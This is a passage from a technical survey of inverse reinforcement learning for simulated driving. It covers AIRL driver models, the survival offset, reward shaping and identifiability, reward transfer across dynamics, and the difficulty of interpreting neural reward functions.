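AIRL cut collisions by a factor of 16 but position error by only 5%. Some of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, because waiting at a junction and going first may both be humanlike, yet the choice soon changes a car's position by many metres. The simulated cars also stopped for visibly less time at stop lines than people did.

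The multi-agent simulation paper reports results for INTERACTION and DeepScenario, a drone dataset with eight locations and many more pedestrians and cyclists. This table covers models trained and tested on recordings from the same dataset. The collision and road-departure figures are for vehicles only, and the DeepScenario collision figures exclude collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

| Model | INTERACTION: error | Collisions | Left the road | DeepScenario: error | Collisions | Left the road |
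|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 17.44 m | 22.59% | 30.65% | 16.73 m | 26.16% | 49.17% |
| Behaviour cloning | 10.28 m | 13.98% | 9.65% | 7.75 m | 14.71% | 10.51% |
| GraphAIRL, fixed offset | 8.51 m | 1.38% | 0.36% | 7.86 m | 1.09% | 0.70% |
| GraphAIRL, adaptive offset | 9.05 m | 0.70% | 0.30% | 7.79 m | 0.67% | 0.61% |
| New model, adaptive offset | 8.34 m | 0.38% | 0.30% | 7.09 m | 0.38% | 0.57% |
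| Recorded road users | 0 | 0% | 0.51% | 0 | 0.16% | 0.83% |

(The errors here are smaller than in the prediction study mainly because they are plain averages. The earlier figures are root mean squares, which give more weight to large errors.)

The new model has a collision rate close to that of the recorded vehicles. Its measured rate of leaving the road is lower than theirs, but most of the recorded departures are probably errors in the annotations.

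Behaviour cloning is a weak comparison for judging the learned reward, because the AIRL models practised in the simulator in addition to learning a reward. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares closed-loop with open-loop training on DeepScenario data from a busy Frankfurt junction. Closed-loop training reduced collisions from 10.13% to 2.08% when the model replanned every second, and from 14.04% to 5.81% when it replanned every half second. Closed-loop training could also account for a large share of AIRL's improvement, but the tasks differ too much to calculate that share.

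A fairer comparison would use a closed-loop method that has no discriminator. Many exist, since most recent methods for traffic models train in closed loop, according to *Analyzing Closed loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (2025).

### Why simulated cars drove off the road

A hand-set bonus also helped the AIRL models. AIRL's reward is negative whenever D is below 0.5, and the discriminator usually recognizes simulated driving correctly, so the average reward in simulation is negative. A car that collides or leaves the road is removed from the simulation and receives no further rewards, positive or negative. In early experiments by Konstantinidis and colleagues, cars left the road immediately.

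Some invented numbers show why. The discount factor is 0.95, as in their experiments, and a full drive has 50 steps.

| Behaviour | Steps | Average reward per step | Discounted total | Total with 5 added per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive normally, but not yet like a human | 50 | −2 | −36.9 | 55.4 |
| Steer off the road | 5 | −4 | −18.1 | 4.5 |

Leaving the road looks less human at each step but earns a higher total reward, because the penalties stop sooner. Adding 5 to the reward at every step gives staying on the road the higher total. Earlier work by Sackmann and colleagues already included this bonus, called the *survival offset*.

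Bonuses of this kind are common in simulated control tasks. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) calls them "alive bonuses" and argues that researchers underemphasize the danger of combining early endings with negative rewards. This danger can also make test results misleading. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward learning, includes two tiny environments that are identical except that every step is worth +1 in one and −1 in the other. A method with a built-in tendency to end episodes early does well in the second environment without learning anything about the task.

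GAIL has the opposite tendency because its reward is always positive, so every additional step increases the total. Kuefler and colleagues ended a simulation when the car crashed, left the road or drove backwards. Some of their policy's advantage over behaviour cloning in staying on the road may therefore come from the sign of the reward rather than from what the discriminator learned about human driving.

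*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that rewards which can take either sign avoid both tendencies. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but the cars still left the road. In practice, the behavior depends on the average reward the discriminator produces, and a strong discriminator keeps that average below zero.

### Does the offset leave the best behaviour unchanged?

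Konstantinidis and colleagues say that adding 5 to the reward promotes survival without changing the optimal behaviour with respect to the discriminator. This is true if every drive lasts the same number of steps whatever the driver does, because all policies then gain the same amount. But adding a constant can change the optimal behaviour when a drive can end early, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains. For example, if a task gives −1 per step until the driver reaches a goal, the best policy goes straight there. Adding 2 makes each step worth +1, so the best policy avoids the goal forever.

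We can work out how much the offset changes the incentives. With a discount factor of 0.95, an endless drive collects a bonus of 5 + 5 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.95² + …, which adds up to 100. A drive that ends after N steps collects

100 − 100 × 0.95^N.

The first 100 is the same for every policy, so it has no effect. The second part is what the car loses by ending the drive, which is 100 × 0.95, or 95, measured from the last step. Adding 5 per step is therefore equivalent to keeping the original reward and subtracting 95 when the car crashes or leaves the road. (If training counts the end of the ten-second simulation as the end of the drive, the penalty starts at about 87 and shrinks to zero.) In effect, the offset serves the same purpose as the explicit penalties that Bhattacharyya and colleagues added to GAIL.

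The theory of *reward shaping*, which studies changes to a reward that leave the best policy unchanged, leads to the same conclusion. A safe change has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, called a potential, and s and s′ are the states before and after the step. A constant potential of −100 gives 100 − 95 = 5 at every step, which is the offset. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that tasks with an ending need an extra condition, usually that the potential is zero in the final state. Without the condition, the best policy can change, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) also explains. With a final potential of zero, the last step would have to add 100 instead of 5, and the extra 95 would cancel the fine and defeat the purpose of the offset.

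The claim is more defensible if training ends with a perfect imitation of drivers who never crash, because the discriminator and the offset then both discourage driving that ends early. But real drivers take small risks. Suppose the policy matches them exactly, so that D is 0.5 and the adversarial reward is zero for every action. A merge into a tight gap that adds 1% to the chance of a crash then carries an expected penalty of 0.95. To avoid that penalty, the policy would accept a fall in D from 0.5 to as low as about 0.28 for one step. The offset therefore favours driving somewhat more safely than the demonstrators, and the discriminator has to counteract this.

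The prediction study's simulation also removes a car that reaches the end of its route. If training treats this removal like any other ending, the offset has the side effect of favouring late arrival.

Another remedy is to learn the value of ending a drive instead of setting it by hand. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which moves each finished episode into an extra "absorbing" state, where it stays. The discriminator learns a reward for that state from the demonstrations and the simulated drives. Crashes are rare in recorded traffic, so the discriminator could learn to give a low reward to the state after a crash. The method requires changes to the simulator, and Konstantinidis and colleagues don't compare it with their offset.

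### Choosing how much survival is worth

A fixed offset creates a further problem when researchers compare models. Because a stronger discriminator gives lower rewards, one network might crash more than another with the same bonus of 5 only because its discriminator was better. The multi-agent simulation paper therefore recalculates the offset in each training round n:

c(n) = r_target − r_mean(n),

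where r_mean is the average adversarial reward of the simulated driving and r_target is the average that the researchers want. With a target of 9, an average of −2 leads to an offset of 11, and an average of −4 leads to one of 13. The paper describes this as balancing robustness (few collisions and road departures) and realism automatically. The adjustment is automatic, but someone still has to choose the target.

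To choose the target, the group trained models with values from 1 to 39, using five training runs for each. Higher targets generally meant fewer collisions and road departures, with the largest gains at the low end. Position error also fell at first, presumably because a simulated car that crashes departs from the real driver's path. Beyond a certain point it rose again, which the group interprets as a loss of realism in exchange for robustness. The turning point was clearest on DeepScenario, where it came at a target of 9. The group used that target for DeepScenario and 33 for INTERACTION.

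These are large compared with what the discriminator usually contributes. With a target of 33, a car that leaves the road in its first step loses about 576 in discounted reward on average. Driving for the full ten seconds in a way the discriminator rates as 1% likely to be real, instead of 99%, reduces the reward by only about 170. With a target of 9, leaving the road in the first step reduces it by about 157.

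The two GraphAIRL rows in the results table come closest to isolating the offset's effect, because they differ only in that term. On INTERACTION, replacing the fixed 5 with the adaptive offset cut collisions from 1.38% to 0.70% but raised the position error from 8.51 m to 9.05 m. On DeepScenario, collisions fell from 1.09% to 0.67% and the position error barely changed. So part of the low collision rate comes from a hand-set term and not from a preference inferred from human driving. The best target also differed by more than a factor of three between the two datasets, so it will probably need to be tuned again for new recordings.

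### What the driver models no longer need

Even with the offset, these models need much less hand-design than the linear rewards or the Volkswagen networks. Nobody has to define features such as closeness or delay, or assume that they combine as a weighted sum. The inputs are basic descriptions of the road and its users, and a single network handles roundabouts, merges and junctions. Because all the vehicles share a simulation, they can respond to one another. The simulated drivers cut corners as people do and merge cooperatively, although no one wrote a reward term for either behaviour.

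The engineer still has to make some choices. The simulation assigns each vehicle its route, so the models learn how people drive along a route but not how they choose one. In the multi-agent paper, the policy observes everything within 50 m, but the discriminator observes only what is within 30 m. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 m in just over two seconds. If a driver slows down for something further ahead, the discriminator's input includes the braking but not its cause.

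The same network is used for pedestrians, cyclists and cars, with a flag to mark pedestrians and cyclists and a different model of how they move. On DeepScenario, where they account for 44% of the recorded tracks, 0.14% of simulated vehicles hit a pedestrian or cyclist, compared with 2.90% under behaviour cloning. However, the new model's predictions of where pedestrians and cyclists would go had an average error of 4.43 m after ten seconds, worse than the 3.99 m from assuming that each would continue at the same velocity.

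## Why many reward functions fit the same driving

Even unlimited recordings of a perfectly consistent driver are compatible with many reward functions. Some of this *reward ambiguity* is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Maximum entropy IRL can still distinguish the doubled rewards from the originals, because it assumes that drivers choose less randomly when the rewards of their options differ more. If a driver choosing once between passing and staying behind passes 60% of the time, doubling the rewards would raise that to 69%.

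The more troublesome ambiguity is about when the driver receives the reward. Because of this ambiguity, AIRL's basic score can't distinguish a driver who enjoys overtaking from one who only wants to get home sooner.

### Bonuses that cancel along a path

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to move reward around in time without changing the best policy. With a potential Φ, as in the analysis of the survival offset, the reward r for a step from state s to state s′ becomes

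r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each step pays the discounted potential of the state it reaches and charges the potential of the state it leaves. Over two steps, the additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and, discounted because it comes one step later, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. The driver can't change the starting state, and on an endless drive with γ below 1 the other term shrinks to zero. Every plan from a given start therefore gains the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. (If a drive can end, the final state's potential must also be zero.)

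Engineers use this kind of reward shaping to speed up learning by rewarding intermediate progress. Bonuses that don't come from a potential are risky. For example, a bonus of 5 for pulling out, with no penalty for pulling back in, would make a car weave between lanes forever. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaped rewards to such bonuses. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the dynamics, only rewards derived from a potential are safe to add.

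If shaping doesn't change how people drive, IRL can't detect it from recordings of their driving. According to results summarised in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024), shaping is the only ambiguity that remains under the maximum entropy model once the driver's policy is known exactly. It still leaves one free number per state. With 1,000 states and five actions, a reward table has 5,000 entries, but a policy contains only 4,000 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

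### The left lane closes

Suppose a car starts behind a truck, moves into the left lane, and then pulls in front of the truck. The true reward is 1 for reaching the front and 0 for everything else, and γ = 1. Let Φ be 5 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | True reward | Φ after the step | Φ before the step | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out into the left lane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
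| Pass and reach the front | 1 | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| Total | 1 | | | 1 |

Both rewards total 1 for the manoeuvre and 0 for pulling out and dropping back again. An engineer who read the shaped reward would wrongly conclude that the driver likes the left lane and dislikes being in front.

Now suppose roadworks close the left lane, so an attempt to pull out leaves the car behind the truck. If the software recalculates the shaped reward from the state the car actually reaches, a failed attempt gives Φ(behind) − Φ(behind) = 0. But a reward learned on state and action has no input for the next state. During training, pulling out always led to the left lane, so the learned reward for "behind the truck, pull out" was 5, and it remains 5 when the attempt fails. Ten failed attempts total 50, while waiting for the truck to leave the road and then driving on gives 1.

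Fu and colleagues describe the same problem for any deterministic dynamics. If action a in state s always leads to state T(s, a), a reward that depends on state and action can include the term γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s). When the dynamics change, this term still uses the old next state, so the terms may no longer cancel across steps.

### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

The basic AIRL discriminator learns a score for each state and action, which ends up as the log of the expert's policy. In their full version, Fu and colleagues also give the discriminator the next state and split the score into two networks:

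f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The two networks, g and h, train together as parts of the same discriminator. Because h enters the formula in the same way as a potential, it can absorb the shaping, so that g represents the reward. The user then discards h and trains a new policy on g alone. Fu and colleagues show that if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, perfect training makes g equal to the true reward plus a constant, and h equal to the value of each state plus a constant.

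In the truck example, let γ = 0.9, give a reward of 1 for being in front, end the task there and ignore the driver's randomness. Then h is 1 in front, 0.9 in the left lane and 0.81 behind the truck, while g is 1 in front and 0 elsewhere. Pulling out scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and staying behind scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81, or about −0.08. The preference for pulling out comes entirely from h. Because g contains no bonus for pulling out, a planner that uses only g gains nothing by still trying to pull out after the lane closes.

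### Two theorems about state-only rewards

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* if it has the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a stated set. The choice of set matters because a reward could be disentangled for every car on a dry road but have a different best policy from the true reward on ice.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics:

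- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward also depends only on the state, and it produces the right policy in training.
- The training dynamics are *decomposable*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect every pair of states.

The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same policy can differ only by shaping. If both depend only on the state, the difference between them can't depend on the action. So Φ must have the same value in all the states that different actions lead to. A car behind the truck can stay there or pull out, which links those two states. A car in the left lane can stay there or pass, which links the left lane to the front. Φ is therefore equal in all three, and the two rewards differ only by a constant. (As with the survival offset, the constant is harmless only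 if a drive can't end early.)

The argument works when each action has a predictable result. With random results, only the average of Φ over the possible next states has to match, which is a much weaker requirement. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, where the next state is the first one 75% of the time, whatever the agent does. Either state can follow the other, so they are linked. But since actions have no effect, an agent that prefers the second state behaves exactly like one that prefers the first. The negative of the true reward therefore fits the behaviour perfectly, even though it depends only on the state, and an agent trained on it can do badly in a world where actions matter.

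The second theorem is a converse claim that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. The claim is too strong as stated, because a shaped reward recalculated from the state actually reached also keeps its best policy under any dynamics. It holds, however, for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If all actions had the same effect, a true reward that depends only on the state would leave the driver indifferent between them, but a learned reward that varied with the action would not.

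### Does driving meet the conditions?

A reward that depends only on the state has difficulty capturing comfort, because comfort depends on acceleration, which is part of the action, and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If the state contains only positions and speeds, such a reward cannot penalise hard braking directly.

An engineer can add the last two accelerations to the state, so that braking and jerk become properties of the state. But this breaks the linking condition, because all the states a car can reach in one step have the same earlier acceleration, the one the car had before the step. So no chain of links can connect states whose earlier accelerations differ.

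Position can cause the same problem when a simple simulator computes the next position from the current speed. The driver's current action then can't affect the next position, only the one after it. All the states reachable in one step from a given state therefore share the same position, so no chain connects different places on the road.

Suppose every recorded trip covers the same one-kilometre road, with γ = 1. A reward of one point per metre adds 1,000 points to every trip, however the person drives, so the recordings can't rule it out. This reward depends only on the state, since speed determines the distance covered in each step. On a new map with a one-kilometre route and a three-kilometre detour, it gives the detour 2,000 more points. Making the reward depend only on the state therefore removes some of the ambiguity but doesn't guarantee that the reward will transfer.

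A linear reward with few features also limits the ambiguity, because a weighted sum of those features can't reproduce most potentials. A flexible neural reward lacks this advantage. In the German driver models trained with AIRL, the discriminator also receives the action, so Fu and colleagues' theorems don't guarantee that the learned reward would transfer.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state. The state-only version recovered this reward up to a constant, while the state-action version learned a shaped reward.

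They then tried two larger tasks. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. It has to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, the simulated ant learns to run forwards, and then they shrink and disable two of its front legs. For each learned reward, they trained a new policy in the altered environment. GAIL has no reward to reuse, so they transferred its policy instead. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

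| Method | Reward depends on | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory version | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Whole-trajectory version | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, transferred policy | No reward | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

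The two AIRL rows give the best evidence, because both versions retrained their policies in the new environment. In the maze, the state-action reward encouraged the point to take its old path, which the wall now blocked. The state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. The comparison with GAIL is less fair, since its policy was not retrained after the change.

The ant result is impressive but incomplete. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn towards its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the original ant ran sideways. The other methods didn't move it forwards at all. However, its score of 130.3 is only about halfway between their scores and the 315.5 achieved with the true reward. State-only rewards can also lower scores when nothing changes between training and testing. In the earlier benchmark, the restriction halved AIRL's score on one task.

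### Blaming the training algorithm

Later studies often found that AIRL transferred poorly. Zhang and colleagues defend the method by proposing a different condition on the dynamics and attributing the failures to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) state their condition using a matrix P, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every other under the best policy. If there are n states, P minus the identity matrix should have rank n − 1. Roughly, this means that the driver can't end up trapped in one of several separate parts of the world. They argue that large problems almost always meet the condition. To support this, they fill P with random probabilities and prove that the rank is n − 1 with high probability as n grows.

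Neither step is convincing for driving. In their basic random model, any state can lead to any other in one step, but a car can reach only nearby states. They extend the proof only to worlds with a limited number of obstacles. More seriously, P averages over the driver's actions, so it loses information about what each action does. The two-state world where actions have no effect satisfies the rank condition, yet the negative of the true reward fits the behaviour perfectly.

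The evidence about algorithms is better. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that improved AIRL's imitation, adds a bonus for random behaviour to its objective. Zhang and colleagues show that this adds a term to the recovered reward:

γα E[log π(a′|s′)],

where α is the size of the bonus and the average is over the next state and action. This term depends on the policy, which in turn depends on the training environment. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), as they analyse it, has no such bonus and leaves no such term. Their proof assumes a demonstrator who simply maximises reward. If the demonstrator also behaved as the maximum entropy model assumes, the same term would appear in the true reward's equation and cancel.

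They learned rewards with PPO, then trained new policies on them with soft actor-critic in five transfer tests, including harder mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. In all five, the new policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with soft actor-critic transferred poorly, whichever algorithm trained the new policy. They also took six snapshots of the reward late in training on each task, and all of them worked. This is somewhat reassuring, because the discriminator tends to forget mistakes that the policy no longer makes.

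### Averaging all the compatible rewards

A planner with recordings from only one environment still has to use some reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose averaging all the rewards that fit the recordings. They argue that picking one at random is too optimistic and that preparing for the worst one may be too cautious. The set of rewards that fit is unbounded, so they restrict it without favouring any policy in advance.

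Under the maximum entropy model, the average of the compatible rewards is the log of the expert's policy. Each compatible reward is this log plus some shaping, and the shaping averages out because every potential in the set has an opposite. The basic version of AIRL learns this same score, which is a reasonable compromise for someone who knows nothing else about the driver. One can estimate it without a simulator by counting the expert's choices in the recordings.

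However, the average has the same weakness as a guide to new conditions. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where they had reversed the direction in which each arrow action moved the agent. The planner largely tried to repeat the expert's actions.

### Watching the same driver under different dynamics

Recordings from another environment can remove some of the ambiguity that more recordings from the same environment can't. If the driver waits patiently behind the truck when the left lane is closed, a reward of 5 for each attempt to pull out no longer fits. The only ambiguity left is shaping that can't be detected in either environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general framework for determining which ambiguities a combination of data sources removes.

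Knowing the expert's policy exactly in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a difference large enough in theory can be too small when data are limited. They extend their two-state example with a second environment in which one action has a tiny effect in one state. In theory, this identifies the reward, but the negative of the true reward still explains both experts' behavior almost perfectly, so a finite set of recordings could easily fail to rule it out.

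Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are by the angles between their sets of undetectable rewards. Large angles mean that little shaping can go undetected in both. If the angles are large enough and the learned reward fits the experts in both environments closely enough, it will also work well under any other dynamics. Recordings from a single environment can guarantee transfer only to small changes in the dynamics. The two researchers ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train another car in another city. Their results suggest that reusing the reward for a slightly heavier car in the same city would be much safer.

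*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses where the expert demonstrates next. The method first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each environment, it then calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to changes in the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The next demonstration takes place where that response would be most informative. The loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Error can remain in new environments that depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

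In one experiment, the method could choose among 100 random mazes. Without its first phase, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes with no way to reach a goal. An expert who wanders around an open maze without preferring any part shows that all those places have equal reward. The closed left lane is informative in a similar way.

Villin and colleagues also tested rewards on 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations in random problems with 20 states. The table shows the loss in the worst of these environments, multiplied by 100 (lower is better). Every pair of environments in the uniform training set differed strongly, while some pairs in the mixed set were much more alike than others.

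| Method | Uniform set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| All environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

When demonstrations came from only one environment, IRL transferred worse than behaviour cloning, so a learned reward does not always transfer better than a copied policy. Most of the improvement in the uniform set came from using several environments, while careful selection helped more in the mixed set.

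These problems are tiny compared with driving. Villin and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert has the same reward in every environment. Recordings of different people in different vehicles don't satisfy the second assumption, because the drivers may differ in their preferences as well as in what their vehicles can do. In a simulator, the same person could drive different vehicles or on different road surfaces, but each new demonstration would still take a skilled driver's time.

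## Why a neural reward function is hard to inspect

If recordings can't determine which reward a driver has, an engineer would at least want to read the learned reward before a planner maximises it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, expect this to be easier than reading a policy, because a goal can be simple even when the behaviour that achieves it is complicated. In an example they quote, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport can't predict a single turn but knows where the car will end up.

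A linear reward with a few named features comes close to this ideal, but neural rewards often fall short for several reasons, which require different remedies.

### Spread-out computation, equivalent rewards and missing goals

The most familiar reason is that a neural network spreads its computation over many parameters. The Volkswagen attention network has 4.55 million, and none of them represents a dislike of tailgating. An engineer can compute the output for any given scene, but can't tell from reading the parameters what the output will be in a scene nobody has tried.

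Even a small reward table can be hard to interpret, because rewards that differ only by shaping are equivalent. In the truck example, the driver's aim was unclear from the shaped reward of 5 for pulling out and −4 for reaching the front, although every number was visible.

An adversarial reward may also contain no separate statement of a goal. If training succeeds, the score in basic AIRL approaches the log of the expert's policy, and GAIL's reward approaches a constant. A score equal to the log of the policy is as complicated as the policy itself, so it lacks the advantage that Michaud and colleagues hoped for. Even a perfect inspection tool would find only a description of the driving in AIRL's score and no information in GAIL's reward.

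The driving systems covered so far have these problems to different degrees:

| System | Computation spread over a network | Equivalent rewards that look different | No separate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward (Huang and colleagues) | No | Partly, if features overlap | No |
| Cost map from laser scans (Wulfmeier and colleagues) | Yes, but people can view the map | Partly | No |
| Volkswagen attention planner | Only in choosing the weights | Partly, if features overlap | No |
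| GAIL highway policy (Kuefler and colleagues) | Yes | No lasting reward to compare | Yes, fades to a constant |
| Augmented AIRL (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, apart from four hand-written terms | Yes | Yes, approaches the expert's policy |
| AIRL driver models (Konstantinidis and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, approaches the policy or fades |

In the driver models of Konstantinidis and colleagues, the discriminator receives the action as well as the scene, so its score can reflect the demonstrators' habits rather than a goal. The survival offset is the easiest part of the reward to interpret, because the researchers set it themselves, either directly or by choosing a target.

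### What the attention planner reveals

The Volkswagen planner is partly readable. Its network outputs 15 weights for named features in each planning cycle, and an engineer can plot them as the car drives. Because the scoring step is linear, the difference in score between two candidate trajectories splits exactly into one contribution per feature.

In the earlier example of a car behind a slow vehicle, temporal attention produced cost weights of 0.72 on distance from the lane centre and 1.38 on lack of progress. Compared with staying in the lane, changing lanes lowered the progress cost by 1.10 and raised the lane-centre cost by 0.43, so its total cost was 0.67 lower. Given the weights, this fully explains why the planner preferred to change lanes.

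An engineer can't tell from the weights 0.72 and 1.38 why the network produced them, or whether it would produce them again if the slow vehicle in the scene were a cyclist. To find out, the engineer has to run the network on modified scenes, one at a time, and check the weights for each.

Even the named weights can be misleading. Hard braking raises both the acceleration and jerk features. If the two rise and fall together across the candidates, the network can shift weight from one to the other and barely change the ranking. Someone reading a plot of the weights might then conclude that acceleration no longer matters, although the car drives as before.

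### Whether attention weights explain a decision

The attention weights may not explain how the network arrived at its reward weights. Researchers in language processing have long disputed this kind of explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested networks that classify text and answer questions. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of how much each word mattered. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace could also find very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, which makes it hard to call either set of weights the reason for the prediction.

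Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights one input at a time and kept the rest of the network fixed, although all its parts had been trained together. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They partly succeeded, but the new weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model, so the original weights had captured something about the task. On some datasets, a network that weighted every word equally did about as well, so attention had little to explain there. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

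Jain and Wallace's objection applies to the Volkswagen planner's trajectory attention. The context vector has 256 numbers, each a weighted sum over 312 entries. Keeping all 256 sums fixed and the total attention at 1 imposes 257 conditions on the 312 attention weights, which leaves at least 55 independent ways to change them. Small changes of this kind leave the context vector, and therefore the predicted reward, unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also applies, because the trained network computes its attention weights from the entries, so they can't vary freely. The weights are still hard to interpret, because each entry blends several candidates, and an entry with a low weight but large numbers can contribute more than one with a high weight and small numbers.

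Temporal attention is easier to defend as an explanation because it acts directly on named reward weights. An engineer can delete any of the ten cycles, rescale the rest and see whether the planner would have chosen another path. Comparing temporal attention with a plain average, which gives every cycle equal weight, would also show whether the learned mixing matters, but Rosbach and colleagues' results don't include this comparison.

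Newer driving research hasn't settled the dispute. In Benabdelouahad and colleagues' simulations, drivers had different rewards and their attention matched those rewards, so the attention weights weren't arbitrary, but it's unclear how much the weights affected the drivers' decisions. Hu and colleagues list "correlation vs causation" among the limitations of a 2020 driving model that outputs an attention map along with each control action. An attention map can suggest which trajectories or objects to remove in a test, but the test is needed for evidence that they affect the model's output.

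### Two reviews that disagree

Recent reviews differ on whether learned rewards are interpretable. Hu and colleagues (December 2025) include IRL in imitation learning and rate explainability as a challenge for that category. They write that imitation learning's "black box" nature prevents formal verification. Rahmani and colleagues (April 2026) group IRL with adversarial imitation and list the recovery of interpretable rewards among the group's strengths.

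The six works that Rahmani and colleagues list as representative of the group do little to support their claim. Maximum entropy IRL produces readable weights, which Ziebart and colleagues could convert into seconds. AIRL produces a neural reward that matches the true one only under strict conditions. None of the other four recovers a reward. They are GAIL, Kuefler and colleagues' highway version of it, and two extensions by Bhattacharyya and colleagues. One of the extensions adds penalties for crashes and hard braking, but these are readable because people wrote them. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that GAIL bypasses reward recovery and that many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

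Rahmani and colleagues also credit Sackmann and colleagues with recovering interpretable rewards that capture diverse driving styles. The later driver models from that line of research can't represent these differences because they have no input for a driver's style.

Hu and colleagues make the opposite mistake. They summarise 15 studies that they classify as IRL and list each one's limitations, including computing demands, unstable training and, in one case, reward ambiguity. They don't list poor interpretability for any of the 15, although they do for a behaviour-cloning study in which the model steers from camera images. They say one of the IRL methods, which outputs a map of costs over space and time, addresses the problem of a "black-box policy".

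Both reviews give a single verdict on IRL methods, even though the methods differ in how easy their reward functions are to inspect. IRL can produce a weighted sum of named features, which is fairly readable, or a discriminator's output, which usually isn't.

### Probing a reward with altered inputs

An engineer can still test a neural reward function from the outside. Michaud and colleagues did this with networks they had trained directly on the true reward, which should be easier than inferring it from demonstrations. In one small grid world, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and then covers that square.

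They computed a *saliency map*, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after the step. The true rule also needs the image before the step, to see where the goal was. This suggested that the network had learned to pay 1 whenever no goal was visible, and hand-made images confirmed it:

- With the goal removed, the network paid close to 1 although the agent had reached nothing.
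- With two goals, reaching one of them paid close to 0.
- With many goals, the reward was a large negative number.

The wrong rule was harmless in a new world with two goals. The reward values changed a great deal, but a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The rule would be harmful in a world with an object that deleted all the goals, because the learned reward would send the agent straight to that object.

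The same thing happened in Seaquest, an Atari game where the learned reward depended mostly on the score display. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the reward became noisy. A policy trained on the noisy reward scored 540, which is 58% of the 934 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. With the display in place, the equivalent share was 41%. Saliency maps can therefore show what a reward depends on, but a large change in the reward's output doesn't necessarily mean worse behaviour.

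Their only driving example is hypothetical. A dashboard light comes on whenever a human brakes, so a learned reward might favour braking when the light is on, regardless of what is on the road. An engineer could test for this by switching the light on and off in the input.

### Simplifying a reward without changing its best policy

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, address the problem of equivalent rewards by adding a shaping term to the learned reward and adjusting that term until the total is easier to display. In one version they look for a sparse reward, which is close to zero on most steps, and in another for a reward that changes little from one step to the next.

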